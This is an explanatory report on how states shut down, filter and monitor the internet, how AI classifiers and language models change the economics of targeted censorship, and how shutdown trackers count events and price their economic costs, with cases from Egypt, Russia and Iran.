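# State control of internet infrastructure and AI-enabled surveillance, censorship and persuasion

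## What a state can do to a network, and what AI adds

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of a communication platform, for a population or a place. The definition in the UN human rights office's *Internet shutdowns* (OHCHR, 2022) includes both total blackouts and measures that leave the network up but stop large numbers of people from using social media or messaging. Governments tend to order shutdowns during protests, elections and armed conflict. Such orders were once rare, but York calls them routine in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026), with a record number in 2024 and a higher one in 2025. In 2026 Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown recorded in the yearly survey by the monitoring group Freedom House (Hendrix and Jahangir, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, 2026).

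Governments can also act more selectively by blocking single pages, reading what particular people write, having posts deleted, and publishing propaganda. Targeted control is censorship, surveillance or repression aimed at chosen content or people. It has traditionally required many readers, censors and writers, and artificial intelligence can now do part of their work. How much that helps a government depends on where in the network it has access and what it can read there.

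### One message, from phone to reader

Suppose a woman in a provincial city photographs police in a square and posts the picture, with a line of text, to a public channel on a foreign platform. A reader across town opens it a few seconds later. By then the post has left the country and come back, and a state could have interfered at every stage.

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) divides a censor's work into prescription (deciding what to suppress), identification (recognising it in the traffic) and interference (stopping it). AI mainly affects the first two, because ordinary network equipment has dropped connections for decades.

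A state can require censoring software on every device, though Hall and colleagues consider this hard to do at scale and easy to get round. It can also make software for evading censorship harder to get. Iran blocked the Google and Apple app stores during the 2022 protests and later reopened only Apple's (Feldstein, Alimardani and colleagues, *New Digital Dilemmas*, 2023). More than 90 percent of Iranians use Android phones, so the block on Google's store cut most of them off from the usual source of virtual private networks (VPNs), which evade blocks by sending encrypted traffic through servers abroad.

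The post travels from the phone to the mobile operator. Operators hold state licences and have local staff, so they usually obey government orders. An operator can cut mobile data for a district or a whole country, which amounts to a blackout wherever few homes have a fixed line. It can also throttle the connection, slowing it until services become unusable. OHCHR notes that some governments push phones back to 2G, an old standard on which the woman's text might get through but her picture probably would not. Iran has used mobile curfews, and Feldstein and colleagues describe data on the major carriers being unusable from four in the afternoon until one in the morning.

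The operator can also filter traffic, using a rule to decide what gets through. The usual rule is a blocklist of forbidden words, site names or addresses. An allowlist instead stops everything except approved services or users. In 2020 Iran used an allowlist that let through only three kinds of traffic and cut any connection its equipment could not identify.

Encryption limits filtering. The woman's phone encrypts the post before sending it, so the operator cannot read her words or see her photograph. It can still log who connected to which address, when, and how much data passed. Often it also learns the name of the site, because many encrypted connections send that name unencrypted at the start. The state needs deep packet inspection to use such clues. This method examines the content and pattern of traffic, not only its address. A splitter copies the traffic to a cluster of computers for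 analysis while the original travels on. Hall and colleagues rank this among the most expensive and most powerful methods of identification. Blocking by address costs less, but routers can hold only a few thousand blocked addresses, and a large service may share its addresses with sites the government does not object to.

The next point in the network is the international gateway, often state-run, where traffic enters and leaves the country. A government that controls it can filter or cut off all foreign traffic in one place. But equipment there misses traffic between users inside the country, and there is more of that traffic once people move to domestic apps.

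The post becomes readable again at the platform, which has to decrypt it to display it. A state can order the platform to remove a single post, name the person behind an account, or search for banned terms and for digital fingerprints of banned images. China makes search engines keep lists of blocked terms as a condition of their licence. Hall and colleagues observe that such pressure gets a censor inside encrypted traffic but uses up political capital with the companies. A foreign company may refuse, leaving the government to fall back on blocking the whole platform, which cuts off all its other content along with the photograph of the police. With end-to-end encrypted private messages, only the phones at either end hold the keys, so the company has no text to hand over.

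Finally, the state can respond to a photograph posted online by publishing a denial under it or making it hard to find. Feldstein and colleagues describe Iranian officials flooding online spaces with disinformation to split the opposition, and posting videos of forced confessions on the messaging service Telegram to frighten people.

A government that firmly controls all these points may never need a shutdown. For this reason, OHCHR warns against judging a country's online freedom by its shutdowns alone.

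### The dictator's dilemma

The dictator's dilemma was long the standard explanation for why rulers tolerated an open internet. Waging Nonviolence's *The political costs of clamping down on the internet* (2011) credits the term, in this sense, to Christopher Kedzie. Open communications help the economy grow but also let dangerous ideas circulate, and a ruler who closes them to contain those ideas shuts the country out of the information economy. As more of the economy moves online, closing the network does more economic damage.

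Many people took this to mean that the internet would weaken authoritarian governments. *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2003) tested that assumption early on in eight countries, including China and Cuba. *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* (Kerr, 2023) describes how the protests of the early 2010s persuaded rulers that the network threatened them, just as affordable censorship and surveillance systems went on sale worldwide and using them became less damaging to a government's reputation. Kerr also cautions that the dilemma treats a government as a single rational actor, when policy actually results from rival agencies, old habits and imitation of neighbours. That caution seems right to both methodological sceptics and users of the model, since the model still explains why governments that censored newspapers heavily often left the internet fairly free.

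A second problem goes by the same name. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that repression blinds the ruler, because frightened people hide what they think. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn this into a small model. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone has looked, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets a cheering crowd. An unpopular one gets a cheering crowd with probability *q*, which rises with repression. After the cheering, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

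*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* = 0.4, cheering raises the estimate to 0.87 under light repression (*q* = 0.1), but only to 0.43 under heavy repression (*q* = 0.9), so the ruler learns almost nothing from it. The ruler must then choose between paying to mobilise the security forces against a threat that may not exist and gambling that the cheers are sincere. Very repressive rulers mobilise, because their forces are already standing ready and mobilising them costs little. Moderately repressive rulers may gamble and lose, as Nicolae Ceaușescu did in Romania in 1989.

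In the basic model, the ruler and the opposition see the same crowd. But a state that can read private conversations knows something its opponents do not, which gives it a reason to keep those conversations going.

### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt is the classic case of a ruler choosing to close the network. Shortly after midnight on Friday 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the country dropped off the internet. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, reconstructed the event from routing data, the announcements networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. The previous evening, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses were visible to the outside world. Roughly 2,500 of them vanished within 20 minutes, and soon only 176 remained. Few companies handled Egypt's international traffic, and most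 of the undersea cables led to one exchange under the state telecoms company, so the government had only a few companies to give orders to.

Arnaudo, Alva and colleagues reviewed more than 600 earlier incidents of internet censorship and found no complete disconnection on this scale. Egypt may have gone so far partly because it had few other ways to censor the internet. According to *Unplugging a Nation*, a study of the government's media strategy, the state was used to monitoring people but had built no filtering bureaucracy like China's or Iran's. Dainotti and colleagues note that a full cut-off is coarse but simpler to carry out than selective blocking.

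One network, whose customers included the stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, stayed up at first. Observers guessed at the time that the government was trying to limit the damage to the economy. That network went offline too on the evening of 31 January. The OECD, a research body of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown cost $18 million a day and about $90 million in all, and thought the long-term damage to foreign investment might be greater (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011).

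The protests grew despite the cut-off. According to CBS News, the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the cut-off itself made them grow, by alerting people who had paid no attention to politics and sending them outdoors to find out what was happening and check on relatives. This is plausible, but Egypt alone cannot prove it, because organisers had already called for mass demonstrations that Friday. Dainotti and colleagues say only that the blackout may have brought more people out. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

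Meanwhile, the government made Vodafone send out texts that officials had written, as Satter (2011) reported in *Vodafone*. One of them, which reached a journalist on the Sunday while the internet was still off, appealed to "honest and loyal men" to confront traitors and criminals. Vodafone said that emergency rules left it no power to change the wording, and that it could not lawfully have refused the order to disconnect its customers. The state could therefore still broadcast over the phone network, but it could not watch or join online arguments while the internet was off.

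### What classifiers and language models change

Mubarak's government had no quick way to find the few thousand posts that mattered among millions. The old tools for this were keyword lists and human readers. A keyword list costs almost nothing to run, but it matches letters, not meaning. It misses misspellings, nicknames and photographs, and it blocks historians who use the same words as organisers. Human readers understand irony and context, but they are slow, and the state has to pay, train and trust them.

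A classifier is a program that sorts items, such as posts or faces, into categories. Its makers collect examples that people have labelled, say "calls for a protest" and "everything else", and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The program then gives each new item a score, and its operator sets the threshold at which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more of what the operator is looking for but also produces more false positives, which are items or people wrongly flagged.

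Suppose, hypothetically, that people send ten million messages a day and 1,000 of them interest the police. At ten seconds a message, reading them all would take nearly 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the wanted messages and wrongly flags one percent of the rest would pass on 950 wanted messages and about 100,000 innocent ones, which 35 people could read in a day. More than 99 percent of its flags would be wrong, but it would still cut the reading staff by a factor of about a hundred. If the police acted on the flags without reading the messages, about 100,000 innocent messages a day would get someone into trouble.

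Classifiers need labelled examples, and a new slogan or scandal may require new ones. Large language models reduce this need. They are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. An official can describe the unwanted material in an ordinary sentence, in many languages, and change the description the same afternoon. The model can take account of the surrounding conversation, summarise a person's posts over a year, and draft a reply in a chosen tone. Earlier systems used separate tools for these jobs, but one model can now do some of the work of censors, informers and propagandists, with uneven accuracy.

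Hall and colleagues cite signs from 2016, before the current models, that censors were using machine learning. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) write in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, but they take that claim from earlier literature. Their own study is a qualitative comparison of six deployed systems in democracies and autocracies, so it can't be used to estimate the savings.

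None of this lets a state read an encrypted message. A classifier can sometimes infer the type of traffic, such as video or a VPN, from the size and timing of packets, but it cannot recover the words. AI that can read text at low cost therefore makes access to readable text more valuable to a state, above all on platforms it can compel to cooperate.

### Cheap to order, expensive to endure

A shutdown takes little to start, just an order and a few obedient companies, but losses mount every day it lasts. Targeted control first requires inspection equipment, trained staff, access to platforms and laws to compel them, but extending it to another post or person then costs little.

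As a rough model, if a shutdown costs a country *D* dollars a day and the government orders *n* days of shutdown a year, the country loses *nD* a year. Targeted control costs *K* to build and *r* a year to run, so over *Y* years it is cheaper when *K* + *rY* is less than *nDY*. With the OECD's figure for Egypt and one five-day blackout a year, *nD* is $90 million. AI lowers *r*, which is mostly wages, and the part of *K* spent on labelling examples. It does not give the state a gateway or leverage over foreign companies.

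The sum assumes that a ruler treats the country's losses as his own, which he often does not. Shopkeepers and exporters bear most of the cost of a shutdown, while the state pays for inspection equipment from its own budget, so a government may have good reason to keep choosing shutdowns even though they are worse for the country. A shutdown can also disrupt a crowd's coordination immediately, whereas the files that inspection helps build on its members are more useful later.

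Shutdowns also interfere with online surveillance and persuasion, which work only while people are online. During a blackout, a state has no posts to classify, contacts to map or audience to address, so the better it becomes at using the network, the more it gives up by cutting it. A government can reduce this loss by closing off the global internet while keeping a national network running. Iran tried this during its near-total shutdown of November 2019 but ran into many faults, according to Feldstein and colleagues. If such a network works well, the state can keep watching and talking to people who can no longer reach the outside world.

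Cheaper targeted control might reduce shutdowns, making the two what economists call substitutes, or increase them, making the two complements. Theory does not settle which. In the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, managing information through controlled elections accompanies more repression when a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build, and replaces repression when the ruler can choose its level fairly freely.

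## Counting shutdowns and reading the datasets

If cheaper targeted control were replacing shutdowns, there should be fewer shutdowns. This is hard to check because counts for 2025 differ widely. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted 313 shutdowns. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPN services, counted 212, and Pulse, the measurement service of the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, counted about 96. Much of the gap comes from their different rules about what to include and where one shutdown ends and the next begins.

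### How outsiders detect a shutdown

Governments often don't acknowledge the shutdowns they impose. Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Access Now's report on 2025, found that authorities acknowledged only a third of shutdowns during protests, excluding India, where the law requires them to publish the orders. Trackers therefore rely on projects that measure the network independently.

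Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), based at the Georgia Institute of Technology, combines several signals. It tracks routing announcements, which showed Egypt's networks vanishing in 2011. It also probes addresses around the world by sending small test messages and counting the replies. Finally, it measures background traffic, the junk that infected and badly configured devices constantly send to random addresses, including blocks of addresses that nobody uses. A monitor on an unused block receives junk from nearly every country, so when one country's junk stops, that country has probably lost its connection.

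An operator can switch off mobile data and still announce its IP addresses to other networks, so routing data can look normal while millions of phones are offline. Traffic volumes show these shutdowns better. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, publishes the volume of requests it receives from each country and network on Cloudflare Radar.

None of these signals reliably shows a platform block, because the rest of the network keeps working. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) looks for blocks using volunteers, who install an app that tries to open a list of sites and services from their own connections. OONI then compares the results with those from an unfiltered connection. The evidence is thin where there are few volunteers.

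Local shutdowns are easy to miss. Kreitem (2024), in *Why it is Challenging to Measure Regional Shutdowns*, explains that a national shutdown cuts traffic and connectivity by around 50 percent, while the total loss of one region may lower the national figure by no more than 10 percent. Traffic also falls during ordinary events, as it did in Spain during a semi-final of the 2024 European football championship. Many operators also register their IP addresses at their headquarters, so traffic lost in a province isn't recorded as lost there.

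For these reasons trackers also use press reports, government orders and local contacts, and they have to judge whether an outage was deliberate. In October 2025, for example, Cameroon lost much of its connectivity while officials were counting votes and people were protesting. Operators blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio list the outage as a shutdown, arguing that the quick repair suggests tampering. They also list a second shutdown for the Central African Republic, which gets its internet through Cameroon. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) uses the same outage to show how hard it can be to tell a shutdown from an accident.

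### Three sets of rules

*Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project (STOP)* (2023) sets out the rules for the shutdown database that Access Now keeps with help from #KeepItOn, a coalition of campaign groups. STOP covers full cuts, throttling and blocks on platforms where people can talk to each other, whether imposed by governments, armed groups or foreign militaries. Each entry is a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions with the same circumstance, justification, method and perpetrator, so two weeks of nightly internet curfews can be one entry. India is an exception, because officials there may issue a separate order for each cut, and STOP records such cuts individually. Where no particular event set off a shutdown, any disruption after service has been back for 24 hours is a new entry.

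Pulse has relied more on technical evidence. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a platform block only if it is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten most used web services. Pulse excludes censorship of news sites and outages caused by malicious activity, and it marks a shutdown as over when traffic returns to 80 percent of its earlier level. The audited data contain 916 events in 61 countries from 2019 to 2025, 404 of them in India (Mitchell, in *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*). Of the 916, 70.8 percent lasted a day or less and 95.4 percent ended within 30 days. The figure of about 96 for 2025 comes from the Pulse tracker page in January 2026, before the audit.

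Several governments cut the internet during school exams to stop cheating, and the number of these shutdowns depends heavily on what counts as one. Access Now makes one entry per exam period, so Iraq's 36 nationwide cuts and 16 cuts in its Kurdistan region in 2025 became six entries. Worldwide, Access Now lists 11 exam shutdowns for that year and Pulse lists 59. If Access Now had counted each Iraqi cut separately, its total would be 57. The two lists probably differ in other ways, so some of the agreement between 57 and 59 may be coincidence. The difference also affects exams' share of all shutdowns that year, which is under 4 percent in Access Now's STOP dataset and roughly 60 percent in Pulse.

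Top10VPN, whose business gives it an interest in publicising censorship, estimates the economic losses from shutdowns. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* counts only what it calls major government-imposed outages, 212 of them in 28 countries. It includes throttling down to 2G speeds, merges similar outages that happen at the same time, and stops counting a social media block after 365 days on the grounds that people have moved to other services by then. Jordan's exam restrictions fell below its threshold because they affected only the areas around a few phone masts, for no more than 90 minutes at a time.

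The trackers also sometimes disagree about plain facts. Top10VPN reports that Algeria appeared to impose no exam shutdowns in 2025, while Rosson and Anthonio report that Algeria blocked messaging apps during exams, as it does every year.

### Russia in 2025: 19, 57 or thousands

From early summer 2025, Russian authorities cut mobile internet in one region after another, usually saying this was a defence against Ukrainian drones. Access Now's country table lists 19 shutdowns in Russia for the year, and Top10VPN lists 57. Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring project, logged more than 2,000 local shutdowns and restrictions in July alone, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

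Access Now counts 19 shutdowns in Russia. Two were cyberattacks by Ukrainian hackers on internet providers in Moscow and St Petersburg, and Russian authorities imposed the other 17. Russian authorities also imposed three shutdowns in Ukraine, which the table lists under Ukraine, bringing the total imposed by the Russian state to 20.

Grouping probably explains much of the remaining difference. Suppose officials in ten regions cut mobile data for millions of people every night for 30 nights and always cite drones. A group that logs each local cut would record 300. Top10VPN merges cuts that happen on the same night, so it would record 30 at most. Access Now's curfew rule could reduce the month to one entry, but if its staff decided that no particular event prompted the cuts, they might start a new entry after each full day of service. India's method of one entry per order could bring the total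 back to 300.

Access Now also had a backlog, so its count of 19 for Russia partly reflects how much it had verified by March 2026. Its report *When repression meets resistance* (2026) acknowledges that the Russian government may have imposed hundreds to thousands of disruptions, and describes its own figure as work in progress. Top10VPN also found the local cuts hard to count, and cites a group that estimated more than 600 of them over the summer.

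The long-running bans on Facebook and Instagram in Russia don't explain Top10VPN's higher total, because the 365-day rule excludes them. *Digital isolation*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, reports Top10VPN's figure of 37,166 hours of outages in Russia in 2025. That is more than the 8,760 hours in a year because Top10VPN adds up overlapping outages in different regions and on different services, so the total is not the time that any one Russian spent offline.

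### Totals that change after publication

Access Now adds older shutdowns to its yearly totals as its staff learn of them. It first published 283 shutdowns for 2023 and now has 289. For 2024, it first published 296 (Walker, 2025, *In record year of internet shutdowns, Myanmar leads*) and now has 304.

The 313 shutdowns counted for 2025 are nine more than the revised 2024 total of 304, but 17 more than the 296 counted for 2024 at the same stage. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the 2025 total is likely to grow too, and could grow a lot because of the Russian backlog.

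Top10VPN has lowered its figure for the total duration of shutdowns in 2024 from 88,788 hours, as reported in TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024*, to 70,451. Its headline rise of 70 percent in 2025, to 120,095 hours, is calculated from the lower figure. The rise from the older figure would be 35 percent, but that comparison would mix two versions of the data.

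### What lies behind the rise

Platform blocks account for all the recent growth in Access Now's totals. Rosson and Anthonio count 58 blocks in 2023, 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025, and the number of countries with at least one block rose from 27 to 40.

| Year | Total as first published | Total now | Platform blocks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 283 | 289 | 58 | 231 |
| 2024 | 296 | 304 | 77 | 227 |
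| 2025 | 313 | 313 | 94 | 219 |

The last column subtracts platform blocks from total shutdowns, which works only if each block is one entry in the database, however many platforms it covers. That seems to be the case, since Nepal alone blocked 26 platforms in September 2025, and counting every blocked platform in every country would give far more than 94. If so, all other shutdowns fell slightly while platform blocks rose by more than 60 percent in two years.

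Some of that increase may come from blocks carried over from earlier years. Venezuela's total for 2025 includes blocks that began in August 2024, so a long block can count again each year. Access Now found 54 shutdowns still running when 2025 began and 75 when 2026 began. If governments start new blocks at a steady rate and rarely lift them, the yearly total still rises. Blocks also last a long time in the Pulse data, where the median age of platform blocks still in force is more than 900 days.

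Rosson and Anthonio link 125 of the 313 shutdowns, or 40 percent, to armed conflict, more than to any other cause. They link 64 to protests and political instability and 12 to elections, and they count some shutdowns in more than one group. Myanmar, where a military government is fighting a civil war, had 95 shutdowns, and resistance forces imposed some of them. In the figures as first published, the number of shutdowns rose by ten in Myanmar between 2024 and 2025 and by seven in the rest of the world combined.

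India's count, by contrast, fell to 65 shutdowns, its fewest since 2017 but still the second-highest total of any country. STOP records one entry per order, which makes India look worse beside Russia or Iraq than it otherwise would, but this doesn't explain the fall within India.

### Signs from 2026

No tracker has a full count for 2026 yet. Internet Society (2026) reported early in the year that Pulse had already tracked three election-related shutdowns, as many as in all of 2025. Access Now counted 12 for 2025, so Pulse's three is a low baseline for comparison. Iran's nationwide shutdown, which began on 8 January, may count as only one shutdown in an annual total despite its length.

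Access Now's *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, October 2026) reports that shutdowns with no end in sight are increasing each year. According to CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions*, the work draws on anonymous testimony collected between 2024 and 2026 from places including Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and the island of Annobón in Equatorial Guinea. Access Now argues that people can't always get online again after a shutdown is officially declared over, because equipment may be wrecked or controls may remain. It has also opened a dashboard of ongoing shutdowns, which should make it easier to track how many are in force at a given time as well as how many occurred in a year.

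### Where readers go wrong

The most common mistake in counting shutdowns is to treat them all as equal. In late 2025 Pulse logged a nationwide shutdown in Tanzania that lasted five days and six hours, and a two-day cut in Chomu, a town in the Indian state of Rajasthan, and each counts as one event. A better measure is person-hours, the number of people cut off multiplied by the hours they spent offline. If 20 million Tanzanians and 60,000 people in Chomu lost access (round numbers chosen for illustration), Tanzania lost about 2.5 billion person-hours, nearly 900 times Chomu's 2.9 million. No tracker publishes a full series of person-hours, partly because nobody knows exactly how many people each local cut affected.

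Event counts are even less useful for measuring permanent censorship. Pulse records China's blocking of Google, Facebook, WhatsApp and many other services as a single event. At 2,556 days by the end of 2025, it is the longest event in the dataset. The blocking began earlier, but Pulse counts days only from 1 January 2019, so the figure is the length of the dataset. A ranking by number of events puts India far above China, although China restricts far more of what its people can read.

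Counts of people affected are no more reliable. Top10VPN gives 798 million for 2025. Tom's Guide's *4.6 billion people were affected by internet censorship in 2025* reports a figure nearly six times as large, from a list of just 81 restrictions. The larger figure appears to include people living under bans that began years earlier, such as China's.

Shutdown datasets miss some local and partial cuts, and these omissions are unlikely to be random. Pulse has trouble confirming shutdowns in single neighbourhoods, in sparsely populated areas, on mobile networks, and where a government slows particular kinds of traffic. If governments are becoming more selective, trackers are most likely to miss their newer methods, and a falling count could mean that shutdowns have become harder to detect.

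Better detection can produce the opposite error. Access Now wrote in *#KeepItOn*, a 2024 explanation of changes to its method, that the people who measure shutdowns had greatly expanded their capacity over seven years. IODA can now examine single provinces. In July 2026 Pulse began to accept "unconfirmed" events that it would previously have left out or added late (Internet Society, 2026). These changes raise recent totals compared with older ones. Meanwhile some early evidence has disappeared, including IODA's data from before 2022 and all data from a tool that Oracle used to run. Funding cuts to digital rights groups lower the totals, since groups with less money find fewer shutdowns. The revised totals show a 3 percent rise for 2025, which is too small to distinguish from these effects.

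Secondary sources also misreport figures. UN Geneva (2026) reported at least 300 incidents in more than 54 countries over the last two years, but this appears to be Access Now's total for 2024 alone. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reported 28 blackouts, but Top10VPN had counted 212 shutdowns in 28 countries.

### What the counts can say about AI

None of the trackers records whether a government was also using AI. STOP's 2023 list of fields covers who ordered a shutdown, the official justification, the networks and platforms involved, and whether there was violence. It has no field for surveillance tools or automated censorship, so finding any link with AI requires combining the shutdown data with another source.

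The totals do rule out the claim that governments in general have already stopped ordering shutdowns because they have better tools. Access Now's count reached a record in 2025, after several years in which classifiers and language models had become cheap and widely available. There might still have been even more shutdowns without those tools. Wars and drone attacks drove many of the shutdowns in 2025, and a better text classifier would not serve the same purpose as cutting a region's phones during an air campaign.

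Governments may also copy their neighbours' shutdowns. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre looked at countries with no earlier shutdown on record. In years after a bordering country had a shutdown, 9.5 percent of them recorded their first, compared with about 1 percent otherwise. Neighbours also share wars and crises, so this doesn't prove that governments copy each other, but either explanation would change the number of shutdowns even if AI played no part.

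The growth in platform blocks fits the idea that governments are becoming more selective, but blocking a platform is an old technique. In Myanmar, internet providers have mostly blocked the addresses of banned services, and some have tampered with the system that translates site names into addresses. Neither method needs AI. The blocks could even be a sign that finer control has failed because foreign platforms refused to remove posts.

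Shutdowns in India may have declined because states replaced them with AI tools for monitoring or censorship, because there was less unrest that year, or because local officials changed how they handle unrest. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know when particular states acquired the AI tools, then compare the hours people spent offline before and after in states with similar levels of unrest, using the same counting rule throughout.

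## Pricing a shutdown

A dollar estimate is meant to measure how much damage a shutdown did, which an event count does not show. Top10VPN, a VPN review site, put the cost of the 2025 shutdowns at $19.7 billion, about two and a half times its figure for 2024. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of that, and Venezuela and Myanmar for about $1.9 billion each. Using such figures to predict what governments will do requires knowing how reliable the figures are and how much of the loss falls on the government itself.

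### The COST formula

Top10VPN gets its figures from the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), an online calculator run by NetBlocks, a group that monitors outages. For most countries COST builds on a method that West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, devised for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It starts from GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year:

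direct loss = GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × digital economy's share of GDP

For a regional shutdown, West also multiplies by the share of the population affected, and for a mobile shutdown, by the share with mobile subscriptions. To include knock-on effects, West uses a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere, which makes the total loss about 2.54 times the direct loss. The United States, with a GDP of $18.4 trillion and a digital share of 6 percent, would lose about $21 billion directly and $54 billion in total from a week offline.

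For platform blocks, West uses a different share of GDP, 0.23 percent, which two economists had estimated as the value of free services such as Google, Facebook, WhatsApp and Wikipedia to the United States in 2013. West applies the whole 0.23 percent even when a government blocks only one of these services, and so puts the cost of a one-day block of WhatsApp in Brazil at $39 million.

For sub-Saharan Africa, COST uses a model from CIPESA, a Uganda-based policy group. According to Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, this model adds estimates of lost efficiency and of the extra return investors demand from a riskier country.

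NetBlocks describes the results of its *Cost of Shutdown Tool* as only "rough estimates". The last listed update, in November 2021, added data for 2020. The tool raises some older inputs by a fixed percentage each year. For African figures the rate is 20 percent, which roughly doubles them in four years regardless of actual economic growth. NetBlocks built the tool for campaigning, and one of its staff hoped at the launch that it would make governments "think twice" (NetBlocks).

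Top10VPN also makes further judgements of its own. For part of 2025, Russia throttled many foreign-hosted sites so severely that only the first 16 kilobytes of a page would load. Top10VPN treated this as a platform outage and priced it at $3.73 billion, nearly a third of the Russian total, but called the figure a "high-level approximation". For platform blocks, it counts every internet user in the affected area, including people who never used the platform and people who still reach it through a VPN.

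### The NetLoss calculator

The riots and wars that lead to shutdowns would hurt business even without a shutdown. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) argues that the Brookings and CIPESA methods may overestimate losses because they don't clearly separate the damage done by the shutdown from other damage at the time. West thinks his own total is too low because it leaves out lost tax revenue and damaged confidence.

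The Internet Society's alternative, the NetLoss calculator, works in two stages (Internet Society, 2025). The first uses past data on conflict, elections and earlier shutdowns to predict how long a country's shutdowns will last. The second measures how GDP varies with those predictions, allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation and the age of the population. Using predicted shutdowns is meant to isolate variation in shutdowns that is unrelated to the state of the economy.

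This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by making new shutdowns more likely, which is hard to believe. CIPESA's *Report Launch* (2017) describes losses that continue long after service returns, so last year's shutdown may still reduce this year's output. Conflict also appears in the first stage but has no separate term in the second, so the calculator's estimate of shutdown losses may include damage done by riots.

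The last step turns the result into money:

loss = coefficient × 100 × daily GDP × days × type share

The coefficient comes from the second stage. The type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type, blackout or platform block. In the Internet Society's example, a ten-day blackout in India in 2021, with a coefficient of 0.0000085 and a type share of 35 percent, costs $83 million. India produces about $279 billion in ten days on the GDP figure used there, so the loss is 0.03 percent of output. Applying West's digital share for India, 5.6 percent, to the same GDP would give a direct loss of $15.6 billion, nearly 190 times as much. The type share is also odd, because it lowers the estimated cost of an identical blackout in a year with more platform blocks.

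Yet the peer-reviewed paper behind NetLoss, by Tagat and colleagues, puts the cost much higher, at an average of $86.58 per person for each additional day of shutdown. In their data, countries with shutdowns produce about $7,500 per person a year, or $20.50 a day, so each day offline would destroy about four days' output. The damage may last that long, but more likely the estimate includes some of the harm done by unrest. Closely related methods have thus produced estimates both far below and far above West's, and more elaborate statistics have not yet made the cost of a shutdown more certain.

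### Iran's 88 days offline

Iran cut most of its people off from the global internet on 28 February 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes began, and started to restore access on 26 May, the 88th day. The simplest estimate of the cost is in ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), which presents a calculation by the fact-checking site Factnameh. The International Monetary Fund put Iran's GDP for the previous year at $371.2 billion, or about $1,016 million a day, and a deputy communications minister put the digital economy's share at about 4 percent:

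4% × $1,016 million = $40.6 million a day

Over 88 days that comes to about $3.6 billion. Other daily figures run from $14 million to $80 million.

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | $ million a day | $ billion over 88 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy minister Ehsan Chitsaz | Direct losses in the digital sector | 14.1 | 1.2 |
| Minister Sattar Hashemi | Digital economy, with side effects | 32–38 | 2.8–3.4 |
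| Chamber of Commerce | Direct losses | 30–40 | 2.6–3.5 |
| Top10VPN, using COST | Total from the tool | 37.4 | 3.3 |
| Factnameh | Daily GDP × digital share | 40.6 | 3.6 |
| Chamber of Commerce | Direct and indirect losses | 70–80 | 6.2–7.0 |

Chitsaz's figure (from Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*) and Hashemi's both date from the earlier shutdown in January, so their entries in the last column are calculated as if the daily loss had stayed the same.

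Much of the spread comes from what each person counted. Hashemi estimated losses of 500 billion tomans a day for the core of the digital economy and ten times that for the wider digital economy, including side effects. Chitsaz, from the same ministry, estimated 2,000 billion in direct losses. Afshin Kolahi of the Chamber of Commerce estimated $30–40 million in direct losses and about the same in indirect losses. Some reports, including RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*, presented his combined figure of $70–80 million as indirect losses alone, so adding the direct losses to it would count them twice.

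The cost in dollars also depends on the exchange rate. Hashemi's figure of 5,000 billion tomans was worth $38 million at the central bank's January rate, $32 million on the free market, and $29 million at the rate Independent Persian used when the blackout ended.

Some of the estimates between $30 million and $40 million a day share a source, so they do not all confirm one another independently. Independent Persian's total of $3.287 billion, which it took from NetBlocks, works out at $37.4 million a day. Top10VPN, which uses the NetBlocks tool, gave Context (2026) the same daily figure in January. Factnameh's digital share came from Hashemi's ministry, which did not publish how it calculated its own estimate.

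Factnameh's formula also wrongly treats the whole digital sector as stopped and the rest of the economy as unaffected. Domestic networks stayed up, and the economist Hassan Mansur told Ameri (*Iran*, 2026) that online businesses had lost 50 to 90 percent of their revenue. If the whole sector's output had fallen by that much, the direct loss would have been $20–37 million a day. Mansur also thought that about 70 percent of all Iranian businesses were affected in some way, and the formula omits those outside the digital sector.

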